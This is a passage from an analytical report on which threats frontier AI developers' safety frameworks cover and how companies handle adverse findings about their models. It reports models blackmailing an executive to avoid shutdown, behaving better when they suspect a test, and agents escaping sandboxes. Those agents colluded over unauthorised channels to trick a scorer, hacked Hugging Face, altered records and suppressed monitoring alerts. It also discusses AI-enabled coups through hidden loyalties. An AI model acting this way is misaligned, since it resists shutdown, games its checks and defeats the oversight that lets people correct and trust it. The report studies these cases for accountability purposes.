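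Senator Chuck Grassley had complained for years about the office's spending on contractors and questioned whether it was producing the assessments it existed to write. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, thought that closing it would leave the country less prepared for future wars. Both could be right, but the closure also shows how easily an office can lose its direct access to the secretary. If one official can close an office and have it rebuilt around the department's priorities, its staff have a reason to avoid scenarios that cast doubt on those priorities. Banks have less power over the Federal Reserve, the outside body that writes their stress scenarios.

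### Games about the future of AI

Some wargames now explore how governments and companies might behave as AI becomes more powerful. In Intelligence Rising, one of the best known, teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI developers. They choose which technologies to pursue, whether to regulate them and whether to cooperate, and facilitators decide what happens as a result. Players have included people from government, industry and research.

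*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators observed in 43 games over four years. Races to develop AI tended to destabilise the simulated world, and governments struggled to align companies' interests with their own. Players often negotiated international agreements but found them hard to sustain. Cybersecurity was repeatedly important, and unexpected crises could abruptly change a game's direction.

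These patterns are not forecasts, because the designers chose the players' roles, the technologies available and many of the pressures on each team. A game that starts with several rivals developing a powerful technology is likely to produce a race. If an agreement collapsed in 30 of the 43 games, the 70 per cent rate would describe only these players under these rules. Another 43 games would make the rate more precise but no more accurate about the world. Designers would learn more by changing the rules, for example by making agreements easier to verify, and seeing whether agreements still collapsed. The head of FMC did something similar by repeating the merger game with different assumptions.

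People can also mistake one set of judgments for several independent ones. *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario of rapid AI development from the research group AI Futures Project, drew on wargames, trend data and expert feedback. A reader who cited both the scenario and those wargames as evidence of a coming AI race would count some of the same assumptions twice.

The games are better suited to producing scenarios. An official who has played an AI company's chief executive, and watched a rival steal the company's model, may return to work with security questions that had not come up in any briefing. The facilitators' observations can show that players encountered such problems, but not that they made different decisions afterwards. To find out, researchers would have to compare players' later decisions at work with those of similar people who had not played.

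## Which threats AI developers' safety frameworks cover

Many companies that build the most advanced AI models publish frontier safety frameworks, which list the disasters they have chosen to prepare for. The research group METR, which proposed such policies in 2023, compared 12 of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven companies listed biological weapons and nearly all listed cyberattacks, but only two listed manipulation of the public, and none listed misuse by the company's own leaders.

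Anyone can read these documents and compare one version with the next, so omissions are easier to find than in a war plan. It is still hard to tell why a company left something out.

### From a threat model to a safeguard

A developer starts with a threat model, such as criminals using an AI model to break into hospital computers. It works out what the AI model would need to be able to do for the attack to succeed, and makes that ability a capability threshold. It then tests whether its models have reached the threshold. If one has, the developer must put safeguards in place before releasing it or, for the most dangerous abilities, before developing it further.

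OpenAI went through these steps in 2026 with a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cyberattacks, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of known flaws, but might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a trial led by experts, it wrote an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

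OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and prepared for the possibility that criminals might use the model or that it might attack something without being asked. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities. To check whether Astra would act on its own, researchers set it extremely hard tasks and gave it a chance to cheat by attacking the security systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

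Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, have argued that existing frameworks imply unreasonable confidence. A threshold protects people only if the developer notices that a model is close to it and has working safeguards in place by then. Developers' own statements give this argument some support. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it "is becoming increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that a model has reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so requires more subjective judgment than it would like.

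When a test is inconclusive, developers can assume the worse answer. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company meets its legal duties, OpenAI has treated some models as past a threshold because it could not rule out that they were. This is a good way to handle inconclusive tests, but it does not address dangers the company has no test for.

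### Who could cause the harm

The table compares five developers' safety frameworks by who or what would cause the harm. The entries for Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta describe their 2025 policies, which may have changed since.

| Developer | Misuse by outsiders | Loss of control of its own model | Harm from internal use | Misuse by leaders or staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Sabotage by a misaligned model | Included in the sabotage and automated research thresholds | Plans to monitor insiders; recommends controls that bind even the CEO |
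| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks; manipulation without a threshold | Self-improvement; other loss of control at an exploratory stage | Safeguards for some models during development or large-scale internal use | Mostly a matter of security; mentions malicious insiders for Critical models |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | Misalignment | Safety reviews for some large internal deployments | Not a listed threat |
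| xAI | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons | Listed, with numerical thresholds | No stated condition for halting development | Not a listed threat |
| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Not a listed threat | Stops development if it cannot reduce a critical risk | Not a listed threat |

Coverage varies even for familiar threats. METR listed cyber operations and radiological and nuclear weapons among the threats that Anthropic covered in 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no separate threshold for any of them. The company can still discuss them in the risk reports it now publishes every three to six months, because the threats listed in the policy are only the minimum for those reports.

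Earlier frameworks were weak on internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online review of the 2025 text, welcomed the framework's new attention to misaligned models inside the company, which the previous version had barely mentioned. But the reviewer thought the section on safeguards was too vague to be much of a commitment. Cybersecurity was also the only category whose High threshold required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use.

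In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI had already written down the general threat, but it acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. It had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous. OpenAI now says it needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

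### The company's own leaders

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that the leaders of an AI project could use its AI to seize power. Taking over a country usually requires soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and coups can fail when they refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work instead.

Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways AI could enable a coup. The head of a company or a government could openly build AI systems that obey one person. Someone could also hide that loyalty in systems that an army later adopts, and those systems could pass it on to the models they help train. A small group might also keep the strongest models to itself and use them to plan, hack and persuade far better than its opponents. The proposed remedies include requiring AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, auditing them for hidden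 loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems.

The argument depends on AI that can replace most of the people a coup requires, and on a small group controlling that AI before anyone else has something comparable. Employees, rival companies, courts and armed forces would all have to miss the danger or fail to stop it. Sharing powerful models more widely could also help outsiders build weapons. But a company that expects its models to automate most research is already planning for AI that does its own staff's work, so it can't easily dismiss the idea that AI could replace the people a coup requires.

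Among the frameworks compared here, Anthropic's deals with this threat most directly. For models that can automate research in fields such as weapons development or AI, it recommends that developers show that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. It says controls should restrict employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO". However, Anthropic lists this as a recommendation for the whole industry and says it cannot promise to follow such recommendations alone.

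Anthropic says it plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or models. It would also check for training that departs from the constitution, its published description of how its model Claude should behave. These checks could expose an attempt to build a hidden loyalty into a model, provided that the people making the attempt don't control the logs.

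The constitution tells Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. A leader who wanted such help would therefore have to retrain or replace the model instead of giving it an order. But the people who could do that are the ones the rule is meant to restrain, so the rule is not enough without the monitoring.

OpenAI made a broader promise in an April 2026 statement of principles, pledging to resist letting AI consolidate power "in the hands of the few". Its 2025 framework requires safeguards for Critical models to withstand malicious actors inside the company as well as outside it. The measures against insiders in OpenAI's governance framework, such as screening staff and monitoring unusual activity, are mainly meant to secure models and data. They could catch an engineer who steals a model, but they are less likely to catch a chief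 executive who misuses one, because the chief executive already has permission to use it.

In May 2025, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the people its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. It had previously excluded only insiders working for a foreign state. It reasoned that the weapons threat involved many users getting access to an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one would add little to that risk. For automated AI research, it was more worried about sabotage by the model than about theft. Eight days after the change, it applied the standard to a model for the first time. The timing is awkward, but Anthropic published its reasons. They are plausible for theft, but they do not cover a leader who has no need to steal a model.

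### Persuasion is removed and returns

OpenAI's first safety framework, dated December 2023 in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, tracked persuasion as a catastrophic risk alongside weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous models. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025.

The 2025 framework tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the AI's abilities to severe harm.
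- Tests can measure the relevant ability.
- The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- The outcome was not achievable with the tools available in 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its criteria and that many of the problems it posed needed society-wide solutions. The company kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and continued to investigate influence operations.

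Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that experts were divided over the changes, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was among those with concerns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi objects that the framework covers only specific, measurable dangers that somebody has already named. An influence campaign that swung an election could change who controlled a country's army, even if it killed nobody, at least at first, and experts never agreed on whether it had worked.

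OpenAI created a separate list of "research categories" for some dangers that do not meet its criteria. It studies these dangers but does not tie them to firm thresholds. It put nuclear and radiological weapons on the list because much of the information needed to test for them is classified, but it left persuasion off. Google DeepMind had much the same evidence available and listed harmful manipulation as a threat later that year.

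European rules have since led OpenAI to cover harmful manipulation again, in a governance framework it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in the European Union and California. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no risk levels for it, though it sets three each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It still thinks monitoring after release is better than testing beforehand. This may be right for influence campaigns, because their effect depends on who sees the messages. But under this approach, no test result on persuasion would stop a release.

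### When rivals are less careful

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI argues that its safeguards could do less to reduce the overall risk once such a model is available. To relax them, the company must confirm that the release has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the rival.

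If a rival's safeguards blocked half of all attempts at misuse, OpenAI could let its own drop from blocking 99 per cent to 60 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. The only other constraint would be OpenAI's own judgment about the overall risk. If other companies adopted the same clause, the least careful developer could end up setting a standard that the rest had to exceed only slightly.

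Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put those measures in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

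Anthropic (2026) said the change was meant to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. According to the policy, the total risk depends on what every developer does. If only the careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, and those that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on advanced models.

Suppose five companies each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6 per cent. If one company pauses, this falls to 7.8 per cent, but if its absence raises the risk from each of the other four to 2.5 per cent, the total returns to 9.6 per cent. The pause would then have achieved nothing, although a pause by all five would have removed the whole risk. Anthropic's argument is coherent, but it depends on how much Anthropic's work makes its rivals safer, and the company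 has a commercial reason to overestimate that effect.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model that can automate AI research if it has a clear lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have strong safety measures, but only until its own measures are as good. Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic worries most about this situation, but says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in it.

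In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi says Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if rivals made no similar commitments, so the change was not a complete surprise. But the promise was most valuable if rivals made no such commitments, because a company under no competitive pressure has less reason to release a dangerous model.

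The rewrite also made Anthropic's planning more candid. If the company follows the new rules, it may still accept a grave danger, but it will find it harder to understate the danger. Anthropic will acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, must both approve the risk report. The trust can also request an outside review.

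In July 2026 Anthropic also clarified its threshold for automated AI research, which it considers met if models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if they probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. The second test would not be met if AI made research two and a half times as fast but only kept progress at its earlier pace, when it would otherwise have slowed to 40 per cent of that pace. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, which a steady pace does not indicate. However, the promises to delay and the automatic outside review of heavily redacted reports apply only to models past this threshold, so a narrow definition would postpone both.

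### Looking for threats that nobody has listed

The research group SaferAI has examined how developers decide which threats to list. Its study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework.

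The companies' median score for identifying risks was 16 per cent. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown dangers, because they relied on fixed categories and described no process for finding new ones. OpenAI's 2023 framework did include such a process, according to AGORA. The 2025 version describes a "holistic risk assessment" to decide which capabilities to track.

A company that combined the best practices of all 12 developers would have scored 47 per cent for identifying risks, about three times the median. This suggests that much of the gap reflects developers' choices, because at least one of them had already made each of the stronger commitments. For analysing and evaluating risks, the same combination would have scored only 28 per cent, because SaferAI looked for many commitments that none of the 12 had made.

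Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they judged whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that a company may not do what its document says. They also took their standard from an earlier proposal by SaferAI itself. A low score therefore doesn't show that a company has overlooked any particular threat, but it means outsiders have little basis for believing the company would notice one.

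### What the law requires developers to consider

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which names four such risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other risks, and an appendix gives concentration of power as an example. They must therefore consider the kind of harm that Davidson and his co-authors describe, but they don't have to conclude that the risk is serious.

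The code requires signatories to set measurable risk levels for each risk they identify, including at least one level that the model has not reached. OpenAI's governance framework has no such levels for manipulation, but it is only a public summary, so the full text may contain them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. That threshold is much lower than the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's definition. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model that evades control. Developers must also address risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight. A leader who used an obedient model to take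 over a government would not obviously fit any of the listed types of incident.

Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. The threat of fines makes written promises more credible, but also gives lawyers a reason to keep them vague. OpenAI and Anthropic both meet their legal duties through documents separate from their voluntary commitments. This lets them promise more than the law requires and later weaken those promises without changing what they tell regulators.

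### Why a threat is missing

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends covering only selected domains. It argues that developers have limited time and staff for testing, so they should concentrate on areas where advanced models could add most to the risk of large-scale harm and deal with other harms through other policies. Anthropic gives a similar reason for limiting its policy to the catastrophic risks it considers most important.

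This division of labour is reasonable if somebody else does the remaining work. OpenAI's ban on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations probably catch some misuse, but they don't require anyone to delay a model that is unusually good at manipulation. Boards, courts and regulators are responsible for restraining a company's leaders, but they could struggle to judge how the leaders are using a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

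Lack of evidence explains OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons better than it explains the treatment of threats from leaders, because the company gave a checkable reason and kept working on nuclear weapons. Testing a model cannot show whether a chief executive will try to seize power or whether terrorists will try to build a biological weapon. Developers do measure how much a model would help a terrorist who tried, and they could similarly measure how far a model would obey an order to spy on officials or to build a hidden loyalty into the next model.

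That difference looks like an uneven standard of proof, which can be a sign of discounting. But developers include some scenarios that reflect badly on them, such as their own models sabotaging safety research, so they don't simply avoid unwelcome subjects. A rogue model is a less personal threat than a rogue chief executive, though, because the people who approve the framework can imagine themselves trying to stop it. At OpenAI, the leadership decides whether to accept the safety group's recommendations. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer propose policy changes, which the board must approve.

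Anthropic's recommendation about chief executives shows that a company can put the scenario in writing. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone, on the grounds that rivals might not follow them. This is a strong argument against acting alone on measures that would slow its research, but a weaker one against controls on its own CEO, most of which would work whatever other companies did. No published evidence shows that anyone at these companies deliberately removed the scenario from a framework. Drafts and internal comments could show whether staff proposed stronger controls on leaders and, if the company rejected those proposals, what reasons it gave.

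## What AI companies do with adverse findings about their own systems

AI developers' tests sometimes show their own models behaving badly, and managers have to decide who may see the results. Companies have published many of these results, but current and former employees, most of them unnamed, have accused companies of withholding others. The fullest record concerns July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company and OpenAI disclosed much of what its staff had noticed beforehand.

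### Findings that developers published

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic reported giving 16 models from several developers control of a fictional firm's email account. The messages revealed that an executive meant to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

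Anthropic had seen no such blackmail in real use, and its researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would blackmail anyone outside a laboratory. But in a version where Claude had to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed 55 per cent of the time when it concluded the situation was real, and 6.5 per cent when it concluded it was being tested. If models behave better when they suspect a test, reassuring results from other tests are less reliable. Anthropic released its code so that other researchers could repeat the experiment, but this is not the same as a formal outside review.

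Outside reviewers examined Anthropic's sabotage risk reports. In the first, from October 2025, Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe, and judged it very low but not negligible. Anthropic redacted some passages in the public version. METR read the unredacted text and agreed with the conclusion, though not with every argument for it.

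METR also reviewed two versions of the 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to PulseAugur, a news aggregator, METR again found the risk low. But it was concerned that the model might recognise tests, which would weaken the evidence of good behaviour, and that some bad behaviour might have gone unnoticed.

A company has little reason to hide a finding of very low risk, so these reports are only a mild test of its candour. They are useful mainly because an outsider read the passages withheld from the public and then publicly disagreed with parts of the argument. A port could do the same by sending its full flood study to an independent engineer and giving the town a copy with the pump locations blacked out.

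### Research that reportedly stayed inside

In December 2025, WIRED magazine reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish economic research that reflected badly on AI, such as work on job losses. The article relied mainly on four unnamed people. Tom Cunningham, an economist named in the article, had left the company and told colleagues in a parting message that the team was caught between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate.

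Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that because it puts AI into the world, it should also build solutions to the problems it studies. A spokesperson said OpenAI's economic research had grown in scope since the company hired its first chief economist in 2024.

The Financial Times had published a similar account of Google DeepMind in April 2025, citing seven unnamed current and former research scientists. They described a stricter review of papers and a six-month delay for "strategic" work on generative AI. They also said the company had become more reluctant to release papers that would help rivals or make Gemini look worse than their models. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research and that its new rules preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that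 it blocked papers on security flaws.

Keeping a new design from competitors is ordinary trade secrecy. Holding back an unflattering comparison is closer to suppression, but the people who run Gemini could still have read it and acted on it. A company could likewise still use a forecast of job losses that it didn't publish, so withholding the forecast would mislead the public but not the company. Neither article reproduced a withheld draft, and researchers whose paper was rejected because it was weak may believe it was rejected for its conclusions. Cunningham's message is the firmest evidence because its author is named, but it describes pressure on a team and doesn't identify a particular finding that was removed.

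### What OpenAI knew before July 2026

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, AI agents at OpenAI escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them. Without being told to, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into OpenAI's own research systems. Hundreds of them worked together on the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI had described a small version of this event almost two years earlier, in its September 2024 safety report on its o1 model. It wrote that one hacking test was faulty and that the model got the answer by reaching a part of the test system it was not supposed to use. OpenAI added that when the model's goal "proved impossible, it gathered more resources" and used them in an unexpected way.

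In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported that the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of launching it without keeping the company's own safety commitments, which California law had just made binding. OpenAI thought its framework required safeguards against misalignment only for High-rated models that could also work alone for long periods, and said it had no firm evidence that this one could. This public dispute over misalignment safeguards took place five months before the break-in.

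Signs of this problem began to appear in May. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's people or systems noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
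| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious activity | On-call staff traced it to agents and decided that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity put an internal service out of action | Security staff repaired the service and the tests resumed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A security alert reported unusual activity | Staff investigated and found that OpenAI's agents were responsible |

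Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened. The company already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it on many training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

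OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have". Only the second wording is an admission of fault. Hindsight makes the May observations look clearer than they were, but it is less of an excuse for the decision on 27 June, because by then staff had traced suspicious activity to the agents.

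The team that saw the problem in May and the leaders who dealt with it in July resemble the Israeli officers who had the Hamas plan and the chief of staff who never heard of it. Nothing published shows anyone hiding the observations. On 27 June the on-call staff had the warning and discounted it. OpenAI has not explained the staff's reasoning, but routine may have played a part. Models often earn rewards in ways their trainers did not intend, and OpenAI describes stopping this as "a constant effort". Engineers who constantly deal with cheating models could easily mistake a worse case for an ordinary one, much as the shuttle's engineers came to accept scorched O-rings.

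### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused part of its training, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. The company now monitors the written reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in any training or test where the model uses tools. It is also writing clearer rules on who must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

On 27 June the test continued because nobody had found enough reason to stop it. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

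Suppose a pause costs €50,000 in lost computing time and would prevent a €20 million break-in. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1 in 400. Few engineers could rule out a chance that small within half an hour, so on these figures the rule is sensible even if most pauses are unnecessary. The rule still depends on the alert reaching somebody. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

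### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately used an unauthorised channel to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

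Some agents tried to alter records of what they had done. The investigators concluded that the agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that the agents were not conspiring against their developers. But a company that relies on accurate records would have the same problem whether the agents meant to fool a scorer or a person.

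beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the opening of the report, including its terms. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They took no payment, and stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text.

The limits on what the investigators could study matter more than the redactions. Under their agreement with OpenAI, they looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July. They could not assess the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards or its plans for improvement. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The outside investigation therefore explains much about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but the public has only OpenAI's account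 of why its staff let the test continue on 27 June.

The investigators also could not use the internal model that did about 95 per cent of the activity, because OpenAI had locked it down. To get through the transcripts in time, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models, one of which had played a minor part in the attack. In one case, the reviewing model did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed and reported this, but saw no specific evidence that the model had intended to mislead them.

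### Was the attack foreseeable?

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control.

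California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The figure comes from what OpenAI officials allegedly told his office about losing control of agents during testing (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). The state says OpenAI then refused to give details of all of the incidents, and answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the other incidents were serious attacks or small breaches of the rules.

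OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, and would keep working with Bonta's office. He said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. There is evidence that other labs share the problem. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of incidents in which agents misbehaved across the major companies.

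That reply weakens the charge that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it doesn't show that OpenAI couldn't have foreseen the problem. A problem every developer had met was easier to anticipate, and OpenAI had met it in 2024.

The state's claim is still too sweeping if it means that OpenAI could have predicted this attack from the start. The o1 report gave reason to expect that a model stuck on a hacking test might break out of its limits, but much less reason to expect hundreds of agents to cooperate against an outside company. By the end of June, OpenAI had seen agents communicate without permission and reach the internet, so an attack on somebody else's system was a realistic possibility. Japanese courts disagreed about how firm a tsunami estimate must be before a company has to act on it, but stopping a test costs far less than closing a nuclear power station.

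California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, which is negligible for a company of OpenAI's size, so the changes and the forfeited profits would matter much more. The state may also count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people it says OpenAI misled.

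California's new AI law, SB 53, played little part in bringing the incident to light. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that the law did not require OpenAI to report it. OpenAI announced its responsibility the day after its staff discovered it, though Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in and might have traced it to the company. Fifteen states later demanded more information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

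### How employees can raise the alarm

An employee who thinks a company is ignoring a danger may have signed away the right to say so. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later led the AI 2027 project, refused to sign, expecting to lose about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and it released former employees from the promise.

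In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid staff from criticising them over risks, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked for a culture of open criticism and for no retaliation against people who go public after other routes fail. They argued that whistleblower laws gave too little protection because they mainly cover illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

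SB 53 wrote some of these requests into law. It protects employees of AI developers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of SB 53, to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the power to act. Developers may not use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response, and brief their directors on the reports every quarter.

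The law leaves out many of the people who have complained so far. An economist whose paper on job losses goes unpublished would probably not qualify, because their job doesn't involve safety incidents and the paper doesn't describe a catastrophe. A safety engineer who thought OpenAI had broken its own framework, as the Midas Project alleged, would have a much better claim.

There is little evidence that employees have used these channels. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but their complaint was that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. California's attorney general does not have to publish anonymous totals of reports under SB 53 until January 2027. The attorney general's figure of 80 incidents reportedly came from OpenAI officials, not from an employee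 acting alone.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings" about ChatGPT. If the state can prove this, it would mean that employees raised concerns and someone decided to silence them. So far this is an allegation, and it concerns harm to ChatGPT's users rather than agents that escape a test.

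Whistleblower protection would also have done little about the signs in May and June. It helps people who understand a danger and meet resistance when they report it. The published accounts of OpenAI suggest that the team that saw the agents' behaviour did not convey its significance, and that the on-call staff did not think it serious enough to stop the test. Fear does not seem to have kept either group from warning the public.

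### When candour suits the company

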